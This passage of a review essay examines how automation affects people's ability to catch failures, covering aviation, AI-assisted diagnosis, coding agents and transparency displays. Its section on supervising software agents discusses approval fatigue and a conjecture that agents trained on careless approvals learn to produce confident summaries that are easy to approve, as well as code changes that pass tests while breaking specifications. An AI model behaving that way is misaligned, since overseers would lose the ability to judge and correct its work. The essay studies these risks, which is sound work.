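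An explanation Rouse proposed in 1981 is that controlling a system helps people detect failures if it gives them useful cues and leaves them enough capacity to use those cues. Otherwise it only takes attention away from monitoring. A person tracking a target can feel that the controls respond differently, while a pilot landing blind may be too busy to notice anything else. Endsley and Kaber gave a similar reason for why students understood more when the computer made the choices in the box task. Rouse's explanation also gives some support to Jamieson and Skraaning's doubts about applying results from simple tasks to complex ones, although the studies differed in many other ways.

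### Failures that happen once

People learn to expect failures when an experiment repeats them. In Young's driving experiment, more than twice as many drivers responded to the second failure as to the first. The average response rate would not describe either failure well, and the rate for the first is probably a better guide to how drivers would respond to a failure they meet once in several years.

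Experimenters still have good reasons to repeat failures. If a system fails once in 10,000 cases and each participant works through 30, an experiment needs more than 300 people to produce one failure on average. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* describes a dilemma in studying cars that drift out of their lane without warning. Researchers need several repetitions to measure reliably how drivers respond to failures of different severity, but drivers who meet the same few failures repeatedly become practised at handling them.

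Even when failures are repeated, people can miss many of them. Gawron reports that in the engine-gauge task that Parasuraman, Molloy and colleagues used, people detected 70 per cent of malfunctions when they did the monitoring by hand and less than 40 per cent when automation did it for them. Pilots detected less than 60 per cent. In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman pointed out the problem with staging several failures in one session and instead studied how people detect a single failure.

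Vanessa Bowden, Shayne Loft and their colleagues are among the few researchers who have followed them. An experiment that Loft's group published in 2025 is especially relevant to the lumberjack effect. In simulated air traffic control, 192 people used automation that failed only once. The simpler version highlighted pairs of aircraft that might conflict, and people had to separate them. The more automated version resolved the conflicts itself. Some people used both versions.

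The proportion of people who missed the failure was 42 percentage points higher with the simpler version, the highlights, than with the more automated one. When people had both versions and only the more automated one failed, the miss rate was 8 points lower than for people who had the more automated version alone. Since a miss rate cannot be below zero, at least 8 per cent of the people with only the more automated version must have missed the failure, and so must about half or more of those with only the highlights.

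This is the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. It also differs from what Griffiths and colleagues found with automation that worked in much the same way but failed six times. Their students resolved about as many missed conflicts with either version, and did so faster with the simpler one. The number of failures may explain the difference. People who have never seen the highlighting fail may look only at highlighted aircraft, whereas people who have seen several misses may learn to search the rest of the screen. To test this, experimenters would have to randomly assign people to one failure or several, with everything else the same.

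People with more automation do not always cope better with rare failures. In the robotic arm experiment, the path was wrong only once, and people using the autopilot coped worst. Those steering along the recommended line could see the arm approaching the table. But when a highlight is missing, nothing on the screen draws attention to the failure. Whether simpler automation is safer the first time it fails may therefore depend on whether people can see the failure in the work they still do themselves.

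The group that had both versions shows why the source of a failure matters as well. If the highlighting kept working when the more automated version failed, people detected the failure 23.6 seconds sooner than those with the more automated version alone, and 8 percentage points fewer missed it. If both failed together, 15 points more missed it. Let *q* be the share of failures in which both go wrong together. Adding the highlights reduces missed failures if:

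0.15 × q < 0.08 × (1 − q)

This holds when *q* is below about 35 per cent. An isolated programming error might affect only one of the two functions, but a wrong altitude reading could easily disable both. A designer who has tested only isolated failures would overestimate the benefit of the second aid. (The exact threshold is uncertain because it depends on small differences in one experiment.)

Staged failures can also make automation look harder to supervise than it is. Loft notes that experimenters usually make failures occur at random, so participants can learn how often the automation fails but not when to expect it. In aviation and defence, he has seen people learn which conditions their automation handles badly and anticipate when they will have to step in. Laboratory participants may therefore be less prepared than professionals for a particular failure, even if they are too ready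 for failures in general.

### What accidents can add

Accidents avoid the artificiality of staged failures. The 26 aviation accidents and incidents that Endsley classified come from *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019). The 58 per cent that involved lost awareness or being out of the loop correspond to 15 cases. Endsley also found that pilots had been confused about what the automation was doing in 27 per cent and had trouble operating it in 36 per cent. A case could count more than once. (The last figure cannot be quite right for 26 cases, since nine would be 35 per cent and ten would be 38.)

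In the same classification, complex automation that did not behave as expected or as the situation required contributed to 61 per cent of cases. Pilots selecting the wrong mode or accidentally disconnecting the system contributed to 38 per cent, and wrong inputs to the automation to only 8 per cent, or two cases. These figures support testing other failures as well as sudden losses of function. They also suggest that wrong inputs, which were central to the Turkish Airlines and 737 MAX crashes, may be less typical than those famous cases imply.

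The list mostly leaves out failures that crews handled safely, so it does not show how often a failure leads to an accident. Suppose crews of highly automated aircraft meet 1,000 failures and handle 990 safely, while crews of simpler aircraft meet 100 and handle 95. The list would contain ten accidents with high automation and five with low, even though only 1 per cent of failures led to an accident with high automation, against 5 per cent with low. If the crews of highly automated aircraft had met 100 failures instead of 1,000, the list would be the same, but their accident rate would be 10 per cent.

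The 58 per cent figure has a similar limitation. It is the share of recorded cases in which people had lost awareness, not the chance that lost awareness leads to an accident. To judge whether lost awareness makes an accident more likely, investigators would need to know how often it also occurred in failures that crews handled well. They would have to assess awareness without knowing the outcome, since it is easy to conclude after a crash that the pilots had not understood the situation.

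Endsley also uses Gawron's list to argue that the cause of a failure makes no clear difference to its outcome. But the cases are on the list because something went wrong. If pilots catch nearly all failures of one kind and few of another, both kinds can still look equally serious among the listed cases.

*A comparison of automation and mechanical related accidents in air carrier operations* (2002) drew a broader set of accidents from the US National Transportation Safety Board's database for 1983 to 1999. In a regression, mechanical problems contributed significantly to the total number of accidents (p = .04), but automation problems did not. The F test's degrees of freedom imply only 16 data points, presumably one for each year, so the regression could easily have missed a real contribution from automation. The database also contains only accidents, so it has the same gap as Gawron's list.

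## Whether the trade-off holds for advice from AI systems

Much of the automation in the experiments so far followed rules written by people, such as rules for highlighting aircraft that might conflict. Today's AI systems learn from examples. They include large language models, which answer questions, write software and increasingly act on a user's computer, and programs that mark suspicious spots on medical scans. When these systems fail, they seldom visibly stop working and more often give wrong advice, so noticing a mistake usually matters more than manual skill.

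Fixed-rule aids can also fail silently, but someone who knows the rule can work out what it will miss. This is much harder with a language model, because whether it reports a problem can depend on how the user words the request. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, gave four models 64 written radiology cases, each describing a lung nodule and a separate emergency, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. The models mentioned the emergency almost every time when asked for all significant findings, but in only 8 to 53 per cent of cases, depending on the model, when asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule.

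A doctor reading a good account of the nodule would see no sign that anything was missing. Shin expects complacent doctors to overlook the missing findings too, but infers this from older automation research because no doctors took part in the study.

How far that older research applies is uncertain. Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, reviewed 52 papers on how people work with automation and concluded that findings about controlling technical systems cannot be applied directly to office work. Many tasks in that research involve physical control in an emergency. Someone checking an AI-written report usually has more time than a pilot and can go back to the source documents.

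The four stages of automation still describe what AI tools do.

| Stage | Example of an AI tool | What the person still does |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Marks a region on a scan | Decides what the region shows |
| Analysing it | Proposes a diagnosis | Judges the diagnosis and chooses a treatment |
| Selecting an action | Drafts a treatment plan | Approves, changes or rejects the plan |
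| Implementing it | Edits files and runs commands as an agent | Sets the goal and checks the result |

The boundaries between levels of automation are less clear for AI advice than in a control room. A program that marks a region of an image has already judged it suspicious, which is a form of analysis. The level can also change within one conversation, as when a doctor asks a chatbot to summarise a patient's history and then to recommend a drug.

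### Doctors who received wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan that tested whether training protects doctors from wrong advice. All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

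Physicians who received the flawed recommendations put the correct diagnosis first in 76.1 per cent of cases, compared with 90.5 per cent for those who received error-free ones. The 76.1 per cent includes the three cases in which the first group's advice was sound. If that group did as well on those cases as the other group, it was right only about 62 per cent of the time when the advice was wrong. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70 per cent of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

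But nobody in the trial worked without AI, so it can't show that the wrong advice misled the physicians. They might have got 62 per cent of those cases right on their own, in which case the advice merely failed to help them.

*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a pilot study of lung cancer detection on chest X-rays, included readings without AI, and wrong advice clearly turned right decisions into wrong ones. Radiologists missed 2.7 per cent of abnormalities without AI, and between 20.7 and 33.0 per cent when the AI wrongly reported that there were none. When the AI wrongly reported an abnormality, false alarms rose from 51.4 per cent to between 80.5 and 86.0 per cent.

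The problem may not be specific to machines. Shin cites another experiment in which physicians who received inaccurate advice on chest X-rays did roughly 40 per cent worse than those who received accurate advice, whether the researchers attributed the advice to an AI or to a human colleague.

Two other experiments compared readers with different amounts of experience. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports the other, in which nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood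 vessels) on brain scans. The table gives the percentage of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly, and the percentage of brain scans that readers rated as unremarkable when the AI's finding was a false alarm.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms, right advice | Mammograms, wrong advice | Brain scans, no advice | Brain scans, wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 | 63.3 | 23.3 |
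| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 | 60.0 | 46.7 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 | 63.3 | 63.3 |

Experience helped in both experiments, but even the most experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The brain-scan percentages come from only 30 readings each, so the study could have missed a modest effect on the experts.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* similarly found that wrong AI feedback reduced accuracy by 9.6 per cent among radiography students and 4.3 per cent among qualified radiographers. The scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* also found that experts and more self-confident people were less likely to follow wrong advice. Experts can often form their own opinion before reading the AI's, and then compare the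 two.

It is less clear whether a sceptical attitude to AI helps. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI system wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most physicians gave those patients more doses and judged the drug more effective for them, regardless of their views on AI or the system's reliability. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. Participants corrected fewer errors when they viewed AI more favourably or when correcting took extra effort. The result for effort fits the older evidence better, since the conditions people work in have generally predicted checking better than self-reported trust has.

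### Mistakes that researchers did not plant

Planted errors are usually frequent, making up half of the recommendations for one group in the Pakistani trial and 30 per cent of the mammogram suggestions after the first ten. If people check less when automation is usually right, they may be less likely to catch any single error from a more accurate system, although there will be fewer errors to catch.

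In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) used mistakes that the AI made on its own. They had 46 physicians in dermatology answer 16 questions each without help. The physicians then saw an answer from CORA, a language model that looks up and cites medical texts, and could revise their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent.

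Readers can use the counts that Chanda and colleagues published to work out how well the physicians did when CORA was right and when it was wrong.

| CORA's answer | Decisions | Physicians right before seeing it | Physicians right after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 73% | 90% |
| Wrong | 92 | 52% | 34% |

A wrong answer from CORA lowered the physicians' accuracy by about as much as a right answer raised it. Their accuracy still improved overall because CORA was right seven times as often as it was wrong. However, its mistakes came disproportionately on questions the physicians found hard, where they were least able to catch errors.

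The citations seemed to make physicians more likely to accept CORA's answers, whether right or wrong. In 48 decisions, the physician began with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one. Physicians who thought at least one source supported CORA's answer gave up their own in 15 of 23 cases, while those who saw no support did so in 2 of 25. This doesn't prove that the citations changed their minds, because Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign whether the sources appeared to support CORA. Physicians who were already unsure may have been more likely to see support in a source.

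The physicians also had to commit to an answer before CORA gave its own, so they had an opinion to defend. A busy doctor who reads the AI's answer first might never form an independent opinion.

### Whether an AI that does more causes more harm

Most of these studies compare AI with no AI, or correct advice with incorrect advice. They show that people follow incorrect advice, but they cannot test the lumberjack effect because they don't vary how much the AI does. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found a group of studies in which the AI always did the whole analysis and the person only accepted or rejected its recommendation. Although the level of automation was the same, the studies had conflicting results on whether experts showed automation bias.

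A few experiments vary the kind of help people get. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues gave people managing simulated uninhabited vehicles either information alone or information with a recommendation. People decided faster and more accurately with recommendations. They seemed to scrutinise extra information more closely when they had no recommendation, but the extra information improved their decisions only when they had one. These results fit the benefit side of the trade-off and count against the idea that people always decide better if they have to work things out for themselves.

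*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compares people's accuracy with and without AI help on 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence. People who got help either saw the AI's two most likely answers or had its help with subtasks. Seeing the answers raised accuracy by 17.4 percentage points over no help when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, accuracy was 5.3 points higher than with no help, but neither this difference nor the difference between the two kinds of help was significant.

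The lumberjack effect predicts that when the AI was wrong, people who saw answers would do worse than those who got help with subtasks. This did not happen in the experiment, although participants adopted wrong AI answers more often than not. Showing two answers may have reduced the harm, because people still had to choose between them.

The closest test of what happens when AI help is removed comes from programming. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 54 computer science students to one of two AI tools and asked them to build a web version of a game like noughts and crosses. One tool was an agent that edited the student's files, and the student could accept or reject each edit. The other was a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so students had to write or adapt the code themselves.

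Students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements. But they did worse on questions about their own program, by more than 0.8 standard deviations, which is usually considered a large effect. They had to say which pieces of code the program contained, what those pieces did and what would happen if they changed. More skilled students understood their code better with either tool, although skill made little difference to how well the agent's users did on the first task.

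All the students then had to add features to their programs with only the chatbot. Those who had used the agent did slightly better, apparently because they started with better programs. When Balepur and colleagues controlled for the quality of the first program, the advantage reversed. However, the agent had improved those programs, so students who wrote equally good ones with the chatbot may have been more capable or persistent in ways that the background quiz did not capture. Random assignment no longer protects the adjusted comparison from such differences.

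The experiment therefore supports the lumberjack account's claims that more automation improves routine performance and reduces understanding, but it does not show that people are worse off when the automation goes away. To separate the effect of understanding from the effect of a head start, researchers could repair every program to meet all the original requirements before asking students to extend it.

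### People who supervise software agents

Experienced developers describe a similar loss of understanding. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in the summer of 2025 and concluded that using agents had made them "cognitively distant" from the code they had to review. One developer spent quite a while working out code the agent had written in order to make a very small change, such as to a font size. In *Hedwig* (2026), 12 of 21 experienced users of coding agents worried about losing their understanding of their code, and 13 worried about subtle bugs passing review.

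The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched an agent while it worked. They tended to give it small, quick tasks and then checked the result. Some read every line, especially when the code had to fit into a larger system. Others took shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent had followed its plan or that code was correct if it passed its tests. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same company, and the interviews did not measure how many errors they missed.

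Tests can give false reassurance. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) made 500 changes to programs so that the programs still passed all their existing tests but no longer did what their documents described. For example, a changed program might accept a roughly similar answer where it was supposed to require an exact match. Sun and colleagues use Endsley's idea of situation awareness to explain what a person overseeing an agent needs to know, but their experiments test AI models, not human reviewers, on finding such changes.

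Schutz, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *The Vibe Paradox*, recorded the on-screen actions and brain activity of 11 people during two 20-minute programming sessions. With a chat assistant, participants asked how the code worked and read it to check changes. With an agent, they described what they wanted the app to do and checked the running app. The brain measure of mental load was no lower with the agent and may have been higher, which resembles the finding that supervising a partially automated car takes about as much effort as driving it.

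This is direct evidence that people check different things when they use an agent, but the sample is tiny. Each person used one tool on their own project and the other on unfamiliar code, so differences between their two sessions may come from the project as well as the tool.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, make the stronger claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that agents produce more material than anyone can review, so people approve actions without much thought, get less practice at the work and become worse at judging it. If developers then train agents on those approvals, the agents may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve, which would weaken review further.

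The interviews with developers and the experiment with students directly support parts of this argument. The claim that months of supervision make people worse supervisors is mostly an inference from Bainbridge, research on being out of the loop, and studies of skill after regular AI use, such as the colonoscopy study. The effect of training on careless approvals is a further conjecture. To test the main claim, researchers could plant errors in agents' work and see whether the same reviewers catch fewer of them after several months.

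Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise, and that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. This is a good reason to expect supervision to be difficult, but it doesn't show that supervisors get worse with experience.

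Data on how people use agents can also be interpreted in more than one way. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to the permissions they grant its coding agent. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97 per cent of permission requests. The Decoder reports that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, and that users give it more autonomy as they gain experience.

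That looks like complacency growing as automation proves reliable, but experienced users may also have learned when the agent needs watching. Approving 97 per cent of requests may be right if nearly all of them are harmless. How often people approve the harmful ones matters more. Anthropic found that automatic checks matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested, so handing over more of the work did not increase the measured risk here.

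### When the AI is right more often than the person

People can follow wrong advice and still be better off with the AI overall. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, the AI system CORA was right in 87.5 per cent of the decisions and the physicians who had seen its answer were right in 82.6 per cent, so they would have done better by always agreeing with it. In 17 cases where CORA was wrong, they switched from a right answer to a wrong one, either CORA's or another. In 61 cases where CORA was right, they kept a wrong answer or switched to another wrong one. Ignoring good advice therefore led to more errors than following bad advice.

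*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* found an even larger gain. Across 1,300 assessments, clinicians corrected 384 wrong diagnoses after seeing the AI's and changed 46 right ones to wrong ones. In 33 of those 46, the clinician's original diagnosis had matched the AI's, so automation bias could explain at most 13. When clinicians rejected the AI's diagnosis, their final one was right only 31.7 per cent of the time. Even professors were right only 42.3 per cent of the time when they did so.

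In a randomised trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), 0.6 per cent of observations became less accurate after pathologists saw the AI's result. In 0.2 per cent, pathologists became less accurate by adopting a wrong AI answer. These rates are low partly because the AI was seldom wrong, so they don't show that pathologists are good at catching its errors.

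If the AI is better than the person, adding the person may not help. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials in which physicians worked with an AI system. Access to the AI improved physicians' performance in two of the trials, but physicians with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in any of them. In one trial, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after the physician's own made no clear difference. Physicians did better with either arrangement than with conventional resources, but did not reliably outperform the AI alone.

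*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation. It assumes that people treat an AI's advice as independent evidence even when it rests on information they have already used, so they count that information twice. If the AI and the person have mostly the same information, the AI alone does better than the two together as soon as it is more accurate than the person. If they have different information, the AI must be more accurate by a larger margin before it does better alone. A doctor who has examined the patient may therefore add more than one who has only read the same scan as the AI.

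Physicians could still have improved on CORA's results. In 94 per cent of decisions, at least one of the two, the physician or CORA, had the right answer, compared with 87.5 per cent for CORA alone. To reach 94 per cent, though, physicians would have had to know which to believe each time they disagreed with CORA. Total accuracy also gives the same weight to an error about a collapsed lung under pressure, which can kill a patient within the hour, as to a misnamed rash, which usually cannot.

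## Whether design, training and the choice of level can reduce the cost of failure

To prepare for failures, designers can automate less, show people more of what the automation is doing, or let work pass back and forth between person and machine. Employers can also train people for failures. To avoid the lumberjack trade-off, a measure has to improve performance when the automation fails without worsening routine performance.

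### Choosing a level

The earlier inequality for choosing between full and intermediate automation applies to any two systems that fail equally often. Solving it for the probability of failure, *p*, shows that the more automated system is better if:

p < b / (b + c)

Suppose a hospital pharmacy can buy a program that lists possible drug interactions or one that approves or rejects each prescription. Compared with the first, the second saves the pharmacist 10 seconds whenever it is right (*b*) and does extra harm equivalent to 990 seconds whenever it is wrong (*c*). The break-even failure rate is 10 / (10 + 990), or 1 per cent. If both programs are wrong on 5 prescriptions in 1,000, the more automated one saves 9,950 seconds and loses 4,950, a net gain of 5,000. If both are wrong on 20, the net loss is 10,000 seconds.

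O'Hara and Higgins report similar advice from Wickens, who suggested that designers consider how likely the automation is to fail when weighing the trade-off. However, the formula treats *c* as fixed, and *c* depends partly on whether anyone notices the failure. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites research in which people detected fewer failures when the automation was more reliable.

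In the pharmacy, suppose that an error the pharmacist misses adds 3,300 seconds of work and one the pharmacist catches adds none. For simplicity, suppose also that the pharmacist catches every error by the simpler program. At an error rate of 1 per cent, the pharmacist misses 30 per cent of the errors, so *c* is 990. The supplier then halves the error rate to 0.5 per cent. The pharmacist now sees fewer errors, checks less and misses 60 per cent of them, so *c* doubles to 1,980 and the break-even point falls to about 0.5 per cent. The improved program only just breaks even, but a manager who still assumed a *c* of 990 would expect it to save 5,000 seconds per 1,000 prescriptions.

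This cannot go on indefinitely, because *c* stays at 3,300 once the pharmacist misses every error. A program that goes wrong once in 1,000 prescriptions then saves 6,690 seconds. Greater reliability may therefore bring little benefit over some range and a large benefit beyond it. Researchers would have to measure *c* at several failure rates to find that range, because a value measured when failures are frequent may be far too low for a system that rarely fails.

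The value of *c* could also be too high. In the air traffic experiment where the automation failed only once, more people missed the failure with the simpler version. If that also happens in real work, *c* is negative and there is no trade-off.

### Showing people what the automation is doing

Wickens proposed transparency as the remedy for the greater harm that highly automated systems do when they fail. In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published the best-known scheme for deciding what to display. Its three levels are levels of information, not automation, and roughly follow Endsley's three parts of situation awareness.

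At the first level, the display shows the automation's goal and proposed action. The second level adds the reasoning, and the third adds the predicted outcome and how uncertain it is. For example, a treatment program might recommend a drug to raise a patient's blood pressure, then add that the fever and laboratory results suggest sepsis, and then predict that the pressure will recover within an hour.

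Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, tested the scheme with students who chose which of two uninhabited vehicles to send on a mission. A decision aid recommended one vehicle and was wrong on 20 per cent of missions. The simpler display showed how much weight the aid gave to travel time, fuel and the risk of discovery. The fuller display also showed which vehicle the aid rated better on each factor, how it had calculated the scores, and which conditions, such as rain, it had taken into account.

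In the first experiment, 73 students accepted 92 per cent of correct recommendations with the fuller display and 88 per cent with the simpler one. With the fuller display, they were no better at rejecting wrong recommendations and were more inclined to agree with the aid whether it was right or wrong. Tatasciore and colleagues found the same pattern when they pooled this experiment with five others from their research programme. Fuller displays also led to faster decisions and lower workload.

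These displays therefore improved routine performance but left performance about the same when the aid failed. The improvement is useful, but it isn't the remedy Wickens had in mind. The design of the task may explain why the displays helped so little with failures. If the aid overlooked the rain, its graph had no rain symbol, and the student could notice the omission only by comparing the graph with the map. A student who read only the graph saw a neat calculation that favoured the wrong vehicle.

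Whether people make that comparison seems to depend on how much they expect errors. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) describes an earlier experiment, *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, in which participants knew how reliable the aid was. The fuller display helped them reject wrong advice when the aid was less reliable, but not when it was highly reliable. In another experiment, by Bhaskara and colleagues, people with a fuller display became worse at telling right advice from wrong.

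Researchers have tried several ways to get people to use the extra information. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues let students choose when to see the fuller display, expecting them to read it more carefully if they had asked for it. In two experiments, students chose it on 39 and 43 per cent of missions, and 33 of the 161 students never did. They chose it more often for missions they thought were hard, but not significantly more often for missions with a larger penalty for mistakes. Their decisions were no more accurate than with a fixed display.

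Another approach is to show how confident the aid is in each recommendation. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft did this for about half of their 131 students. When the aid was only "somewhat" confident, the students rejected more of its wrong advice but also more of its right advice, and showing confidence brought no overall gain. McGuirl and Sarter had earlier found a similar pattern among pilots in icing conditions. Pilots who could see the aid's current confidence were less prone to automation bias than those who knew only its overall reliability. But many said they always rejected low-confidence advice, some of which was right. These pilots did better when the aid failed but somewhat worse in routine use.

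Telling people to be careful has not worked well either. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, people received a message to take their time and check the display whenever their trust in the aid was out of line with its performance. The message did not make their decisions more accurate, but a fuller display did. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, got better results by explaining before the task which information the aid used. People then followed its advice more and performed better. This improvement also seems to be a gain in routine performance, since it came from following advice more.

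### Awareness and the limits of display

Transparency might still prepare people for failures by keeping them aware of the situation. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 ship navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. More transparency improved the navigators' awareness without adding to their workload, but they took longer to understand the situation when the system displayed its reasoning. A few extra seconds could matter if a navigator had to take over suddenly, though they may not in open water.

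Other evidence on awareness is weaker. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, reviewed the experiments on Chen's scheme. Three reported nothing about awareness, one found small improvements on some measures, and another found no effect. Designers had also interpreted the three levels differently, so displays supposedly at the same level showed different things. Skraaning and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet validated the scheme, although the results for task performance and trust were somewhat better.

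The most realistic evidence comes from three experiments with licensed crews in a full nuclear simulator, which Skraaning and Jamieson report in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*. In the first two, crews performed better when displays showed the activity of interlocks, controllers and other automatic devices that act on individual parts of the plant. In the third, dedicated displays showed what an automated procedure system was doing as it ran the plant, but the benefits did not reappear.

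One possible reason is that the earlier displays revealed activity that was otherwise hidden, whereas a crew can follow much of an automated procedure from the written steps. Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution about extending the transparency principle from simple devices to automation that acts more like a member of the crew. Such systems also rank high in degree of automation, so the evidence for transparency is weakest where the lumberjack effect predicts the most harm.

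Skraaning and colleagues add that showing operators everything would overload them, and cite a 2009 experiment in the Halden simulator in which doing so distracted operators from their main tasks. Electronic stability control in cars silently corrects skids and saves many lives, and there seems little reason to explain each correction to the driver.

MCAS, an automated system on the Boeing 737 MAX, shows the danger of carrying this reasoning too far. Boeing considered a light to tell pilots that MCAS had failed, but later merged it with the warning for a related system. It also left MCAS out of the flight manual. The designers assumed that MCAS was fail-safe and that pilots would never need to deal with it. Hiding automation is reasonable only if that assumption is true, and designers must confirm this before deciding what to leave off the display.

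### Changing the level during work

A fixed level has to suit quiet periods and busy ones alike. With adaptive automation, the system itself changes how much it does. With adjustable automation, which researchers usually call adaptable, the operator makes the change. In principle, people could use a high degree of automation when they are busy and do enough by hand at other times to stay prepared for a failure. (O'Hara and Higgins use "adaptive" for both kinds.)

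*Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation* (Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues, 2015) reports a test of adjustable automation at Idaho National Laboratory. Sixteen employees, four of them with process control experience, each spent about ten hours running a simulated chemical plant. They had to keep seven levels, temperatures and concentrations within range while customers changed their orders and pumps failed.

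The employees used four versions of the plant. In the manual version, they did everything themselves. In the intermediate version, the computer warned them when something was about to go out of range and proposed a correction, which it carried out if they agreed. The adjustable version divided the plant into four sections that the employees could hand over to the computer or take back, with some restrictions on the order. The automatic version ran the whole plant unless they stepped in. The table shows how many seconds per minute, on average, something was out of range, and how often a fault led to a safety shutdown.

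| Version | Minute before a change of order | Minute during the change | Minute after the change | Minute after a fault | Shutdowns per 100 faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 5.9 | 10.6 | 8.0 | 5.8 | 6 |
| Intermediate | 1.8 | 8.1 | 6.7 | 7.0 | 6 |
| Adjustable | 0.8 | 6.4 | 2.2 | 11.9 | 11 |
| Automatic | 0.2 | 4.3 | 1.0 | 16.7 | 13 |

The averages closely follow the lumberjack pattern, with each step down the table improving routine performance and worsening the response to faults. Adjustable automation was meant to combine the routine performance of the automatic version with the fault handling of the intermediate one. Its routine performance came close to that of the automatic version, but its fault handling was clearly worse than that of the intermediate one, perhaps because anyone who handed over all four sections was in effect using the automatic version.

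Le Blanc and colleagues report no significance tests, and participants varied widely, averaging from 2 to 35 seconds out of range after a fault. An earlier experiment at the laboratory, with 101 students, had found no difference between the adjustable and intermediate versions. Neither experiment is evidence that adjustable automation avoids the trade-off.

The break-even formula can also be applied to the averages if the minute before a change is treated as an ordinary minute. Compared with the intermediate version, the automatic version gains 1.6 seconds in an ordinary minute and loses 9.7 seconds in a minute after a fault. The automatic version is therefore better if faults affect fewer than 1.6 / (1.6 + 9.7), or about 14 per cent, of all minutes. The adjustable version is the best of the four only if faults affect between about 11 and 17 per cent of minutes.

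Faults affected 10 per cent of minutes in the experiment and would affect a far smaller share in a real plant, so this calculation favours full automation. But it treats a second out of range as equally harmful whenever it occurs. If a second out of range after a fault does 100 times as much harm as one at other times, the automatic version is better than the intermediate one only when faults affect fewer than about 1 minute in 600. The choice therefore depends heavily on a judgement about how much more harmful those seconds are, which could not be made from the experiment.

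The experiment provides little evidence about awareness. Three times in each 20-minute run, the simulation froze and participants had to report which of the seven values were out of range. The average score was 6.83 out of 7 for the manual version and about 6.95 for the others. "Nothing is out of range" was more often the right answer when the automation was controlling the plant well, so the questions were easier with more automation. On recent events, the scores ranged from 5.81 out of 6 for the manual version to 5.73 for the automatic one. Le Blanc and colleagues conclude that automation reduced awareness, but a difference of 0.08 points is weak evidence for that.

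### Automation that adapts itself

Evidence that adaptive automation improves routine work is stronger than evidence that it helps with failures. In their review for the US nuclear regulator, O'Hara and Higgins found that adaptive automation generally improved task performance. Its effects on awareness were mixed, and in many studies it was unclear whether researchers had measured awareness of the task or of the automation.

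They found only one experiment that directly tested whether adaptive automation helps people detect failures. In 1996, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy had people steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while automation monitored the engines. One group took over the engine monitoring for a while on a fixed schedule. A second group took over on the same schedule, but the automation resumed only if the person was monitoring poorly. A third group had automation throughout. After a period of monitoring the engines themselves, people were about 66 per cent better at noticing that the automation had failed.

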